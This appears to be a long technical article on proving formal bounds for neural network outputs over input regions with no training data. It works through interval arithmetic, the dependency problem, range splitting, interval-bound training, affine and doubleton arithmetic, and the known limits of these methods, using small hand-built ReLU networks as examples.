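# Formal bounds on neural network outputs over input regions absent from training data

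## What it means to bound a network where it has no data

Neural network verification proves statements about all the outputs a trained neural network can give, whereas ordinary testing checks its outputs on a list of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the field's beginnings to networks that act as controllers in autonomous systems. Developers fit such a network to a finite set of recorded inputs and outputs, then connect it to a sensor, a camera or another program. These sources can supply inputs that nobody recorded, and the network still returns an output for each one. A formal bound is a lower and an upper limit on the output, proved to hold for every input in a region, whether or not the region contains any data.

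### How a network computes

A neural network chains together many small calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a fixed number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the recorded ones, and then the weights stay fixed. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), which covers aircraft software, excludes learning in flight because a network that changed in use would no longer be the one that was checked.

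Weighted sums and ReLUs are defined for every number, so the network has an output at every input. Its graph is made of straight pieces that join without jumps, and it bends only where a neuron switches between zero and a positive value.

A small example will serve for the rest of this section. A tank holds up to 10 metres of water, and a pump should run at as many litres per second as the water stands metres high. The pipe bursts above 12 litres per second. Engineers record the correct rate at the eleven whole-metre levels from 0 to 10, and the following network, with water level x and pump rate y, reproduces all eleven exactly:

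y = ReLU(x) + 40·ReLU(x − 3) − 80·ReLU(x − 3.5) + 40·ReLU(x − 4)

The last three terms are zero up to x = 3 and cancel out from x = 4 upwards. Between 3 and 4 they form a spike that adds 20 at 3.5 metres, where the pump runs at 23.5 litres per second.

These weights are hand-picked, and ordinary training on eleven points would probably give a smoother function. But the training error is zero with or without the spike, so low error is no evidence that the spike is absent. Held-out test examples have the same limitation, since each one checks the output only at its own input. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) makes the same point about flight simulations, which cover a finite number of encounters and so cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all of them.

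Statistics can extend test results to new inputs. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, the average error on new inputs drawn from the same source as the data. If the water stands between 3 and 4 metres in one reading out of 10,000, the spike, whose average height is 10, adds only 0.001 to the mean error. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) uses formal proofs to improve generalisation bounds, and the size of the improvement depends on how probable the verified region is. A proof about a rare region therefore does little to improve the bound on average error, but it may still be the proof that matters if one bad output is enough to burst the pipe.

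### Kinds of gap

The allowed input range is the set of inputs a network may receive in use, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A gap is a region of that range with no training or test examples.

Some gaps come from sparse sampling. Recording data is expensive, and most examples come from the system's normal operating range. A tank that is usually half full yields thousands of readings near 5 metres and perhaps none near 9.

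Quantised data, which exist only at separated values such as whole numbers or sensor steps, leave gaps that more readings cannot fill. Over a ten-metre range, a million whole-metre readings leave the same ten intervals empty as eleven readings, one at each metre mark. Training a network to replace a lookup table leaves the same kind of gap, because the table has entries only at its grid points.

A data set can lack combinations of input values even when each value is common by itself. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) describes a measure of this called combinatorial coverage, which is the proportion of valid combinations of two, three or more input values that appear in a data set. Suppose that five inputs have ten possible values each, and that a data set holds ten examples, the first with every input at its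 lowest value, the next with every input one step higher, and so on. Coverage of single values is 100 per cent, but coverage of pairs is 10 per cent, of triples 1 per cent, and of full five-way combinations 0.01 per cent. Continuous inputs must first be divided into a finite number of intervals, so even full coverage does not establish how the network behaves throughout each interval.

Finally, inputs may lie beyond the recorded range. A ReLU network has finitely many bends, so as the input moves in any one direction, the output eventually follows a straight line, which may rise without limit. If a faulty sensor reports a level of 15 metres, the example network outputs 15 litres per second.

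### Gaps that inputs can and cannot enter

If the tank's sensor reports only whole metres, the value 3.5 never reaches the network and the spike does no harm. But a technician may fit a finer sensor, or a programmer may average successive readings to smooth the signal, which turns 3 and 4 into 3.5. Anyone who relies on the gap staying empty needs to show that the sensor and the software around it keep it empty, because the network's weights contain no information about which inputs can occur.

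The same question applies to combinations of values, and usually a person has to answer it. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) has a human expert mark which missing combinations are unrealistic, so that nobody spends money collecting data on them. A box cannot express such exclusions because it sets limits for each input separately. It therefore includes every corner, even one that combines two extremes that never occur together.

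Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs the network will never encounter, but they add that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs it will encounter. Gariel and colleagues ask the applicant to list every external condition a system may meet and the expected proportion of each. Where the list is doubtful, the cautious choice is to keep the region without data inside the allowed input range, even though this sometimes means rejecting a network over an output that would never have occurred.

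### How gaps grow with the number of inputs

More data is the natural remedy, and aviation authorities take it seriously. MLEAP, a two-year study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gave one of its three tasks to the completeness and representativeness of data sets. How far the remedy goes depends on the number of inputs. With ten values per input, a full grid needs ten points for one input and 100,000 for five. The space between neighbouring points grows as well:

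| Inputs | Points in a full grid, ten values each | Distance from the middle of a grid cell to the nearest point, in grid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1.12 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 pixel image) | 10^784 | 14 |

Halving the step gives each of the five inputs 19 values, or about 2.5 million points in total. The data are still isolated points, and a spike like the one in the tank example can fit between any two of them. Bounding the output between points requires a calculation that covers whole regions at once.

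### Specifications, verifiers and the two errors

A specification is a statement to be proved about which outputs are acceptable for a given set of inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output, and the verification problem is whether the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. For the tank, the specification might be that if x lies between 0 and 10, then y lies between 0 and 12. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input inside the region for which the network violates the specification, such as the level of 3.5 metres.

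Verifiers commonly search for a counterexample by negating the output condition. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, whose output should always exceed −5. The verifier writes the input limits and every neuron's calculation as constraints, then adds the constraint that the output is −5 or less. Any point that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample. If no such point exists, the specification holds.

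Shrinking the spike in the tank network tenfold changes the weights 40, −80 and 40 to 4, −8 and 4. The pump then runs at 5.5 litres per second at 3.5 metres, and the output stays between 0 and 10 over the whole range, so the network meets the specification. Interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each neuron separately, nevertheless gives limits of −52 and 62, because it allows for one neuron being at its highest while another is at its lowest, although both depend on the same water level. These limits are correct but too wide to show that the network meets the specification, so an acceptance test that relied on them would reject a safe network, which is a false rejection. A test that only ran the original network at the eleven recorded levels would accept a network with dangerous outputs somewhere in its allowed input range, which is a false admission.

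Two properties of verifiers correspond to these errors. A sound verifier never declares a false specification proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the specification holds. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that soundness prevents missed violations but allows false alarms, which completeness prevents.

For the tank network, it is easy to find a method that is both sound and complete. The graph is straight between its bends, so its highest and lowest values lie at a bend or at an end of the range, and it is enough to compute the output at 0, 3, 3.5, 4 and 10. This approach does not scale to larger networks, because each ReLU is either zero or active, so n of them give up to 2^n cases. Meng and colleagues count 16 for a sample network with four ReLUs. They report that recent tools commonly give up completeness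 to keep soundness and handle larger networks. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the leading verifiers as incomplete in general. They can fail to prove a specification that holds, but what they do prove is true.

In practice, that last guarantee has conditions. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while networks compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded at each step. Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that accounted for this difference, and warn that ignoring it can lead to missed violations. It can also produce false counterexamples, and *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) mentions a report of this happening with Reluplex, an early verifier. Developers also often rescale inputs in separate code before the network receives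 them, as *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out. Unless the specification includes that step, the proof applies to a slightly different system from the one in use.

### Where a specification for an empty region comes from

A formal bound describes what the network will output, but not whether that output is correct. In a region without training data, there is no recorded answer to compare the output with, so the specification of correct output has to come from another source.

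The limit may come from physics. In the tank example, the limit of 12 litres per second comes from the strength of the pipe, and it applies at 3.5 metres as well as at 3. Expert rules are another source. Cordeiro and colleagues cite ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The engineers who designed its software formulated nine properties, one of which is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

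If an older table or program already does the network's job, its outputs can be used to set bounds on the network's outputs. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) finds that specifications still depend largely on human design, and instead derives them automatically from such reference algorithms. Any mistake in the reference then carries over into the specification. A Collins Aerospace talk hosted by MathWorks describes a related approach for networks with few inputs. The verifier splits the input space into regions and proves that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one.

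A smoothness assumption uses the data at the edges of a gap to limit what the correct outputs inside it can be. Suppose an engineer is confident that the correct pump rate changes by at most 2 litres per second for each metre of water. This number is a Lipschitz constant, the most an output can change per unit of change in the input. The recorded rates are 3 litres per second at 3 metres and 4 at 4 metres, so the correct rate at 3.5 metres must lie between 3 and 4. The network with the smaller spike gives 5.5 there, which is safe for the pipe but wrong under this assumption. Because the assumption is about pumps and water, no analysis of the network can confirm it.

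For images and text, these sources are mostly unavailable. Alberti and colleagues write that it is often impractical, if not impossible, to state the correct function for such inputs, and Singh and colleagues explain that a single pixel has no clear meaning of its own. Researchers have mostly settled for local robustness, which requires the output to stay the same, or nearly so, throughout a small neighbourhood of an example whose correct answer is known.

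### Small neighbourhoods around data points

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and argue that the neighbourhoods are too small to provide much information about new inputs. Their main evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the 2021 edition of the field's annual verification competition, the largest neighbourhood allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between images of the same digit and found that, for every digit, even the closest pair differed by clearly more than 0.05 in some pixel. Proofs around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images. Larger neighbourhoods do not solve the problem, because they contain counterexamples. For one training image of a 1, changing pixels by no more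 than 0.2 each can make the network classify it as an 8.

The coverage is even smaller by volume. A neighbourhood of radius 0.05 spans at most a tenth of each pixel's scale, so it contains at most one part in 10^784 of all possible images. But nearly all of those images are visual noise that no one will give to a digit reader, so the volume matters little. The uncovered test images matter more, because the network is meant to read images like them.

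Geng and colleagues instead define regions by which of the network's neurons are active. For each digit, they list the neurons active on at least 99 per cent of its training images and those inactive on at least 99 per cent. For the digit 1, they used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network labels every possible input matching this pattern as a 1. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent, and no test image of another digit. Across all ten digits, about 78 per cent of test images match their own digit's pattern. A looser pattern for the digit 1 includes only neurons that were active on all its training images or inactive on all of them. It matches 1,124 of the test images of a 1, but also eight of other digits.

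The gain in coverage is large, but the proof establishes less than it appears to, because the network itself defines the region. The network also provably classifies as a 1 any meaningless image that activates the right neurons. A follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, since verification needs a definition and people turn to machine learning when they cannot write one down.

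Local neighbourhoods are still worth verifying because, as Singh and colleagues observe, each one contains infinitely many unseen inputs, which no finite test could cover. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes local robustness as the specification that most verification work considers. Local neighbourhoods are less necessary for networks with a few physical inputs, since an engineer can often state a limit for the entire allowed input range, as with the pipe, and leave the verifier to prove it.

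## Interval arithmetic on a small network, and three data points it cannot handle

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to prove a limit over a whole input range. It replaces every number in a network's calculation with a range that contains all the values the number could take. For the tank network with the smaller spike, it gave limits of −52 and 62 on an output that stays between 0 and 10. Working through an even smaller network by hand shows where the extra width comes from and how to remove it.

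### The rules

Write [a, b] for all the numbers from a to b. A ReLU network needs three rules:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Multiplication by a fixed weight w: the result is [wa, wb] when w is positive and [wb, wa] when w is negative, because a negative weight swaps the two ends.
- ReLU: the result is [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)], because ReLU never decreases as its input grows.

Each rule returns a range that contains every possible result. The final range therefore contains every output the network can give, which makes the method sound.

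Programs usually process a whole layer at once and describe each range by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. For a layer with weights W and biases b,

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| is the same table of weights with every minus sign removed. The biases move the range without widening it, and the whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, note that this formula gives the narrowest possible box around the outputs of a single linear layer. Any unnecessary width comes from chaining several steps together.

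### A spike between two data points

Suppose that the allowed input range is [0, 1] and that training data exist only at x = 0 and x = 1, both with target 0. The following network fits them exactly:

f(x) = 10[ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

The network's output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 1 at x = 0.5, falls back to 0 at x = 0.6 and stays there. Neither data point shows this spike, but the network is safe if only outputs above 2 are dangerous.

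One interval pass over [0, 1] goes as follows:

| Neuron | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU | Output weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.4 | [−0.4, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] | 10 | [0, 6] |
| x − 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | −20 | [−10, 0] |
| x − 0.6 | [−0.6, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] | 10 | [0, 4] |

The contributions add up to [−10, 10]. The layer formula gives the same result. After the ReLUs, the intervals have centres 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, and each radius equals its centre, so the output has centre 3 − 5 + 2 = 0 and radius 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. The true range is [0, 1], so an acceptance test that relied on this single pass would produce a false rejection.

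The method is sound, so it cannot make a false admission. Tripling the output weights raises the spike to 3, and every interval calculation on a region containing 0.5 then gives an upper bound of at least 3.

### The dependency problem

Between x = 0.6 and x = 1, all three neurons are active and the ReLUs change nothing. The network is a sum of straight lines, 10(x − 0.4) − 20(x − 0.5) + 10(x − 0.6), in which both the x terms and the constants cancel. The output is exactly 0 throughout. Yet an interval pass over [0.6, 1] gives

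[2, 6] + [−10, −2] + [0, 4] = [−8, 8].

To reach the upper limit of 8, x would have to be 1 in the first and third terms and 0.6 in the second. The whole width of 16 comes from treating the three appearances of x as independent. This is the dependency problem, which also widened the limits for the tank network. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the smallest example. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the interval rules give [−1, 1].

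This kind of cancellation is common in trained networks. In *Spelunking the Deep*, Sharp and Jacobson (2022) sought bounds for networks that represent three-dimensional shapes, where the sign of the output indicates whether a point is inside or outside the object. The main inputs to these networks are only three coordinates, but Sharp and Jacobson found plain interval arithmetic largely ineffective because the linear layers contain so much cancellation.

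Extra layers make the problem worse. Suppose two inputs each lie in [−1, 1] and a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The square of possible inputs becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long as the square's. If the next layer rotates the plane back, the true outputs fill the original square, but interval arithmetic gives a square twice as wide because it starts from the box instead of the diamond. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

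Krukowski and colleagues calculated how interval widths grow when each layer is a random rotation of n-dimensional space. Interval arithmetic multiplies the width by about √(2n/π) at every layer, while the true width grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With 100 neurons per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers the computed interval is about 32,000 times as wide as the input range, while the true output range is about 8 times as wide. This explains why interval bounds for deep networks are often too wide to be useful, although the calculation covers only purely linear networks with random weights, and a trained ReLU network may behave better or worse.

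### Splitting the range into cells

The simplest remedy is to divide the input range into cells and run a separate interval pass on each. Ten cells of width 0.1 give these results for the spike network:

| Cell | Interval result | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four cells from 0 to 0.4 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| [0.4, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0.5, 0.6] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Each of the four cells from 0.6 to 1 | [−2, 2] | [0, 0] |

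No cell has an upper bound above 2, so the ten passes together prove that the network is safe. The dependency problem remains in every cell beyond 0.5, but its effect shrinks as the cell gets narrower. On the flat stretch beyond 0.6, a cell of width w gives the interval [−20w, 20w].

Equal cells are inefficient here because a single pass over [0, 0.6] already gives [−2, 2], so that cell and the four beyond it would be enough. The saving matters more with several inputs, since the number of equal cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Practical verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the regions they have not yet settled.

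A program also has to round every lower end down and every upper end up, since ordinary rounding could push a limit inside the true range. Computers cannot store 0.4 or 0.6 exactly in binary, so the limits of exactly 2 in the table would probably come out slightly above 2, and the proof would fail. Using twelve equal cells lowers the highest limit to about 1.83, which leaves room for rounding.

A tighter specification needs more cells. A hundred cells of width 0.01 are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.1. The output in fact never exceeds 1, but no number of cells can prove this, because some cell must contain 0.5 and extend a small distance t to the right of it, and the upper limit for that cell is at least 1 + 10t. Splitting can still bring the interval limits as close to the true ones as anyone likes.

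### The same function with better limits

Another remedy leaves the range whole and changes the network. The formula

g(x) = ReLU(1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 10·ReLU(0.5 − x))

gives the same output as f for every x. Over [0, 1], each inner ReLU has the range [0, 0.5], so the expression inside the outer ReLU has the range 1 − [0, 5] − [0, 5] = [−9, 1]. The outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], which is exactly the true range. A single pass now proves the network safe, and a pass over [0.6, 1] returns exactly 0.

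Interval limits thus depend on both the function and how a network computes it. Baader and colleagues give a similar pair of networks that compute the same downward ramp, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] for one and [0, 1] for the other. Engineers who reject a network because of its interval limits may therefore be rejecting an acceptable function because of how that network computes it. This raises the question of whether another network can always compute the same function with better limits.

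Baader and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region closely enough for interval arithmetic to give accurate limits. For any tolerance δ greater than zero, there is a network whose interval limits on every box of inputs in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. For single-point boxes, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that neural networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

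The proof constructs the network by first cutting the function horizontally into slices of height δ/2. The part of the network for each slice adds together many local bumps, each equal to 1 over a rectangle of a fine grid and falling to 0 before the next grid points. A cap keeps the sum at or below 1, so the interval result for a slice stays within [0, 1] however many bumps overlap. Slices well below the function's lowest value on the input box evaluate to exactly 1, and those well above its highest value to exactly 0. At most four slices can add error, two at each end of the function's range. The outer ReLU in the spike network's second form also cuts off the excess before it can spread.

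The resulting limits are sound for the constructed network, but not for the function it imitates. In an example from the proof, the function −x³ + 3x has a true range of [−2, 2] over [−1, 1], while a network with five slices gives interval limits of [−2, 1.2]. The network never exceeds 1.2 on this interval, but the function reaches 2. The difference is within the tolerance of 1.6, so an engineer who needed limits on the original function would have to widen these limits by the tolerance.

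In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions. It applies if copies of the activation function can be combined into a curve that never decreases and levels off at both ends. For ReLU, the combination ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Scaling up the input to such a curve makes it nearly a step, and the bumps can be built from these steps.

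The constructions grow exponentially with the size of the function's domain, and Wang and colleagues proved that no efficient general construction can exist under a standard assumption of complexity theory. An engineer may therefore have no practical way of finding an interval-friendly copy of a network, even though one exists. Such a copy would give the network's highest and lowest outputs in a single pass, so building it must be at least as hard as finding that range. For outputs between 0 and 1, finding the range to within a half is trivial, since the answer "one half" is always close enough. For any smaller tolerance, the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

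### Three data points

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that at first seems to contradict these theorems. Their data set has three points on a line: x = −2 with label −1, x = 0 with label +1, and x = 2 with label −1. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the same sign as the label.

Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so neighbourhoods with a radius below 1 do not overlap. A network is completely robust on this data set if its output has the correct sign throughout every neighbourhood of radius below 1 around each point. It is completely provable if the interval limits for each of these neighbourhoods also have the correct sign. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any shape or size is completely provable on these three points.

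The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, so its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond. Over the interval [−ε, ε], each ReLU has the range [0, ε], so interval arithmetic bounds the output by [1 − 2ε, 1]. The lower bound is positive only when ε is below 0.5. For radii from 0.5 up to 1, the network still classifies every point in the interval correctly, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

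In the general proof, a completely robust network has positive outputs just inside −1 and 1 and negative outputs just outside, so by continuity its output at both points is exactly 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever two different inputs to a ReLU network share an output, there is a smaller interval strictly between them whose interval result includes that output. Here that means an interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) whose interval result contains 0. Some neighbourhood with a radius below 1 contains [a, b], and a larger input interval never gives a narrower result, so the interval result for that neighbourhood also contains 0. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the output is positive there.

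To find the smaller interval, the proof breaks the network into elementary steps, such as copying a value, scaling it, adding two values and applying ReLU. Addition is the step that loses information. In the example network, the two ReLU outputs are 1 and 0 at x = 1, and 0 and 1 at x = −1. Both pairs add to 1, and so does their midpoint, 0.5 and 0.5. No single input produces the midpoint pair, but interval arithmetic includes it once the neighbourhood's radius reaches 0.5. The proof then carries such a box back through the earlier steps to the input and shows that it stays strictly inside the original interval.

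The impossibility result and the approximation theorems are consistent because they impose their requirements in a different order. Baader and colleagues fix the tolerance first and then choose a network for it, whereas Mirman and colleagues require a single network to succeed at every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the margin between the output and 0 shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed tolerance.

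A family of networks shows how close one can get. Choose a number s between 0 and 1 and let

h(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(−x − s)] / (1 − s).

The output is 1 between −s and s, falls to 0 at −1 and 1, and is negative beyond those points. Interval arithmetic proves the middle point's classification for every radius below (1 + s)/2, and the outer points' classifications for every radius below 1. Increasing s from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the middle point's limit from 0.95 to 0.995 and the weights from 10 to 100. For any given radius below 1, some choice of s lets interval arithmetic prove all three classifications, but no single s works for every such radius.

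Mirman and colleagues say the theorem partly explains why provably robust networks have low accuracy. The theorem matters less for an acceptance test, because a specification normally fixes a radius and leaves some distance between regions with different required outputs. The hardness result of Wang and colleagues probably matters more in practice.

Another result in the same paper does apply at a fixed radius. Suppose a ReLU network has only one hidden layer and outputs exactly +1 or −1 at each of a set of points, which have alternating labels and are spaced 2 apart. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, an interval proof of radius α fails for at least one of them. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough. The limitation comes from the proof method, since Mirman and colleagues give a formula for networks with one hidden layer that classify these points robustly.

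Later work examined how far these results hold with better bounds or more realistic numbers. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied exact bounds instead of nearly exact ones. Tighter methods can give exact bounds for more functions of one input than interval arithmetic can. With several inputs, however, even the tightest method that bounds each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for some simple functions, including some that only increase.

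*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for networks that use floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, even a discontinuous one, there is a network whose interval limits exactly equal the rounded function's minimum and maximum on every box of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1. This does not contradict the three-point result, whose proof uses continuity to find inputs where the output is exactly 0. In floating-point arithmetic, the output can jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring inputs. Like the earlier theorems, this one shows that a suitable network exists, but an engineer still has to find it by training.

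### Training with interval bounds

Interval bounds on an arbitrary network may be too wide to be useful, but developers can train a network to have narrow ones. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied this approach to larger networks. For each training example, the program uses interval arithmetic to bound every class's score over a neighbourhood of the input. It then computes the training error from the worst scores those bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The interval rules consist of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so gradient descent can still adjust the weights.

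Training introduces the bounds gradually, because wide bounds would otherwise outweigh the ordinary error. Krukowski and colleagues, who reuse most of the settings from Gowal and colleagues, grow the neighbourhood from zero to its full size over the first half of training. They also raise the weight on the worst-case error from zero to one half over the first 10,000 steps.

On the spike network, suppose training adds a penalty equal to the amount by which the upper interval limit over [0, 1] exceeds 2. The penalty is 8 at first. Shrinking the output weights from 10, −20 and 10 to 2, −4 and 2 removes the penalty, because the interval limits become −2 and 2. The network still fits both data points exactly, and the spike falls from 1 to 0.2. The penalty has therefore changed the network's behaviour inside the gap, where ordinary training error has no influence. But if the correct function rises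 to 1 at x = 0.5, this change makes the network wrong by 0.8 there. The second form of the network would output 1 at that point without incurring a penalty, but training may not find it.

This loss of accuracy is large on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Baader and colleagues report that the best network from Gowal and colleagues classified 49.49 per cent of the test images correctly when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. For 32.04 per cent of the images, the interval limits also proved the classification robust. Ordinary networks at the time exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, but without such proof. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues still described a wide gap, with accuracy over 99 per cent for ordinary networks and under 63 per cent for the best provably robust ones. These figures do not measure progress reliably, since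 results depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood.

Tighter bounds take much more computation during training and do not always give better results. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear bounds can increase training time by up to a factor of hundreds. Krukowski and colleagues cite studies in which training with interval bounds, the least accurate kind, gave the best results. Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, points out that training with loose bounds also produces networks that are easier to verify afterwards. This helps an organisation that trains its own network, but an assessor who receives a finished network needs a tighter calculation instead.

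### Affine and doubleton arithmetic

Affine arithmetic reduces the dependency problem by recording where each uncertainty comes from. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Over [0.6, 1], the input of the spike network becomes x = 0.8 + 0.2ε. The three neurons are then 0.4 + 0.2ε, 0.3 + 0.2ε and 0.2 + 0.2ε, all of them at or above 0, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is

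10(0.4 + 0.2ε) − 20(0.3 + 0.2ε) + 10(0.2 + 0.2ε) = 0.

The multiples of ε cancel because the same symbol appears in all three neurons, and this removes the spurious range of [−8, 8]. Affine arithmetic is exact for any calculation that uses only addition and multiplication by constants, across any number of layers.

A ReLU whose input range crosses zero requires an approximation, because its graph bends at zero. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) describes a common one. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the program replaces ReLU(z) with λz plus a new uncertain quantity between 0 and λ|l|, where λ = u/(u − l). The line λz approximates the ReLU, and the new quantity covers the error.

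Over the whole range [0, 1], all three neurons of the spike network need this approximation. The multiples of ε again cancel, but the three new quantities do not, so the result is [−4.8, 5]. This is about half the width of the interval result, but still too wide to prove the limit of 2. If the verifier splits the range at 0.6, affine arithmetic gives about [−1.33, 1.67] on the left and exactly 0 on the right. The verifier now needs only two cells to prove the network safe, compared with five for plain intervals.

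Szász and Bánhelyi compared methods on six published ReLU networks. Alongside affine arithmetic they tested symbolic propagation, which also stores each neuron as a linear function and adds a new variable at each uncertain ReLU. With inputs in intervals of width 0.02, the average widths of the output ranges were as follows:

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Plain intervals | Affine arithmetic | Symbolic propagation |
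|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 1024 | 1088.51 | 9.35 | 1.20 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 6 × 500, mild adversarial training | 96.23 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 6 × 500, strong adversarial training | 29.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Symbolic propagation took about four to five times as long as plain intervals on a graphics processor, but still only a few thousandths of a second. With input intervals of width 0.1, its output intervals stayed narrower than 5, while those from affine arithmetic reached a width of 843 on the 4 × 1024 network. Szász and Bánhelyi do not explain the difference. They describe the same ReLU approximation for both methods, so the difference may be due to how their program stores coefficients and rounding errors. The table is therefore weak evidence against affine arithmetic in general.

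The last two rows concern adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed examples found by an attack program to the training data. Mild adversarial training made the network's plain interval limits almost three times as wide, although the symbolic limits became narrower. A network can become less sensitive to its inputs yet harder to verify with interval arithmetic, so an assessor who used only plain intervals could reject the more robust of two networks.

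Krukowski and colleagues tested affine arithmetic and doubleton arithmetic, a method used to solve differential equations rigorously. A doubleton represents a set of possible values as a centre plus two parts. One part holds the linear dependence on the inputs, and the other collects the accumulated errors in a coordinate system that the program can rotate to fit them. The rotation keeps the errors from growing each time the calculation encloses them in a new box. Like affine arithmetic, doubleton arithmetic is exact for linear layers.

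Krukowski and colleagues also ran each network on 1,000 random inputs from the same neighbourhood. The true width of the output range lies between the spread of those sampled outputs and the proved width. Near the boundary between two classes, affine limits on networks trained for handwritten digits came close to the sampled spread. Interval limits often covered every probability from 0 to 1, so they gave no information. Affine and doubleton arithmetic produced nearly identical widths, but the computation doubletons require grows with the cube of the largest layer's size, and they were too slow even for a small image network on CIFAR-10. The researchers recommend affine arithmetic, though they found that its advantage shrinks for networks trained with interval bounds over large neighbourhoods, because plain intervals are then already fairly narrow.

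Engineers are starting to use these calculations outside image classification. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) study networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. A manufacturer may know a material's stiffness only as a range, and want the resulting range of stresses in a part. The usual method runs two searches for every point of the part, one for the lowest stress and one for the highest. With 10,000 points and 100 steps per search, the network must run two million times. Faza and colleagues found that direct interval methods were much faster and still accurate.

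One of the compared methods trains a network to output a lower and an upper value directly. These values are predictions, not formal bounds, and training needs a penalty to discourage the lower one from exceeding the upper one. Interval and linear bound propagation do give formal bounds, but only on the outputs of the network that substitutes for the simulation. Bounding the stress in the real part also requires bounds on the error between the network and the simulation, and between the simulation and the part.

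## An aircraft fuel gauge: bounding the error between test points

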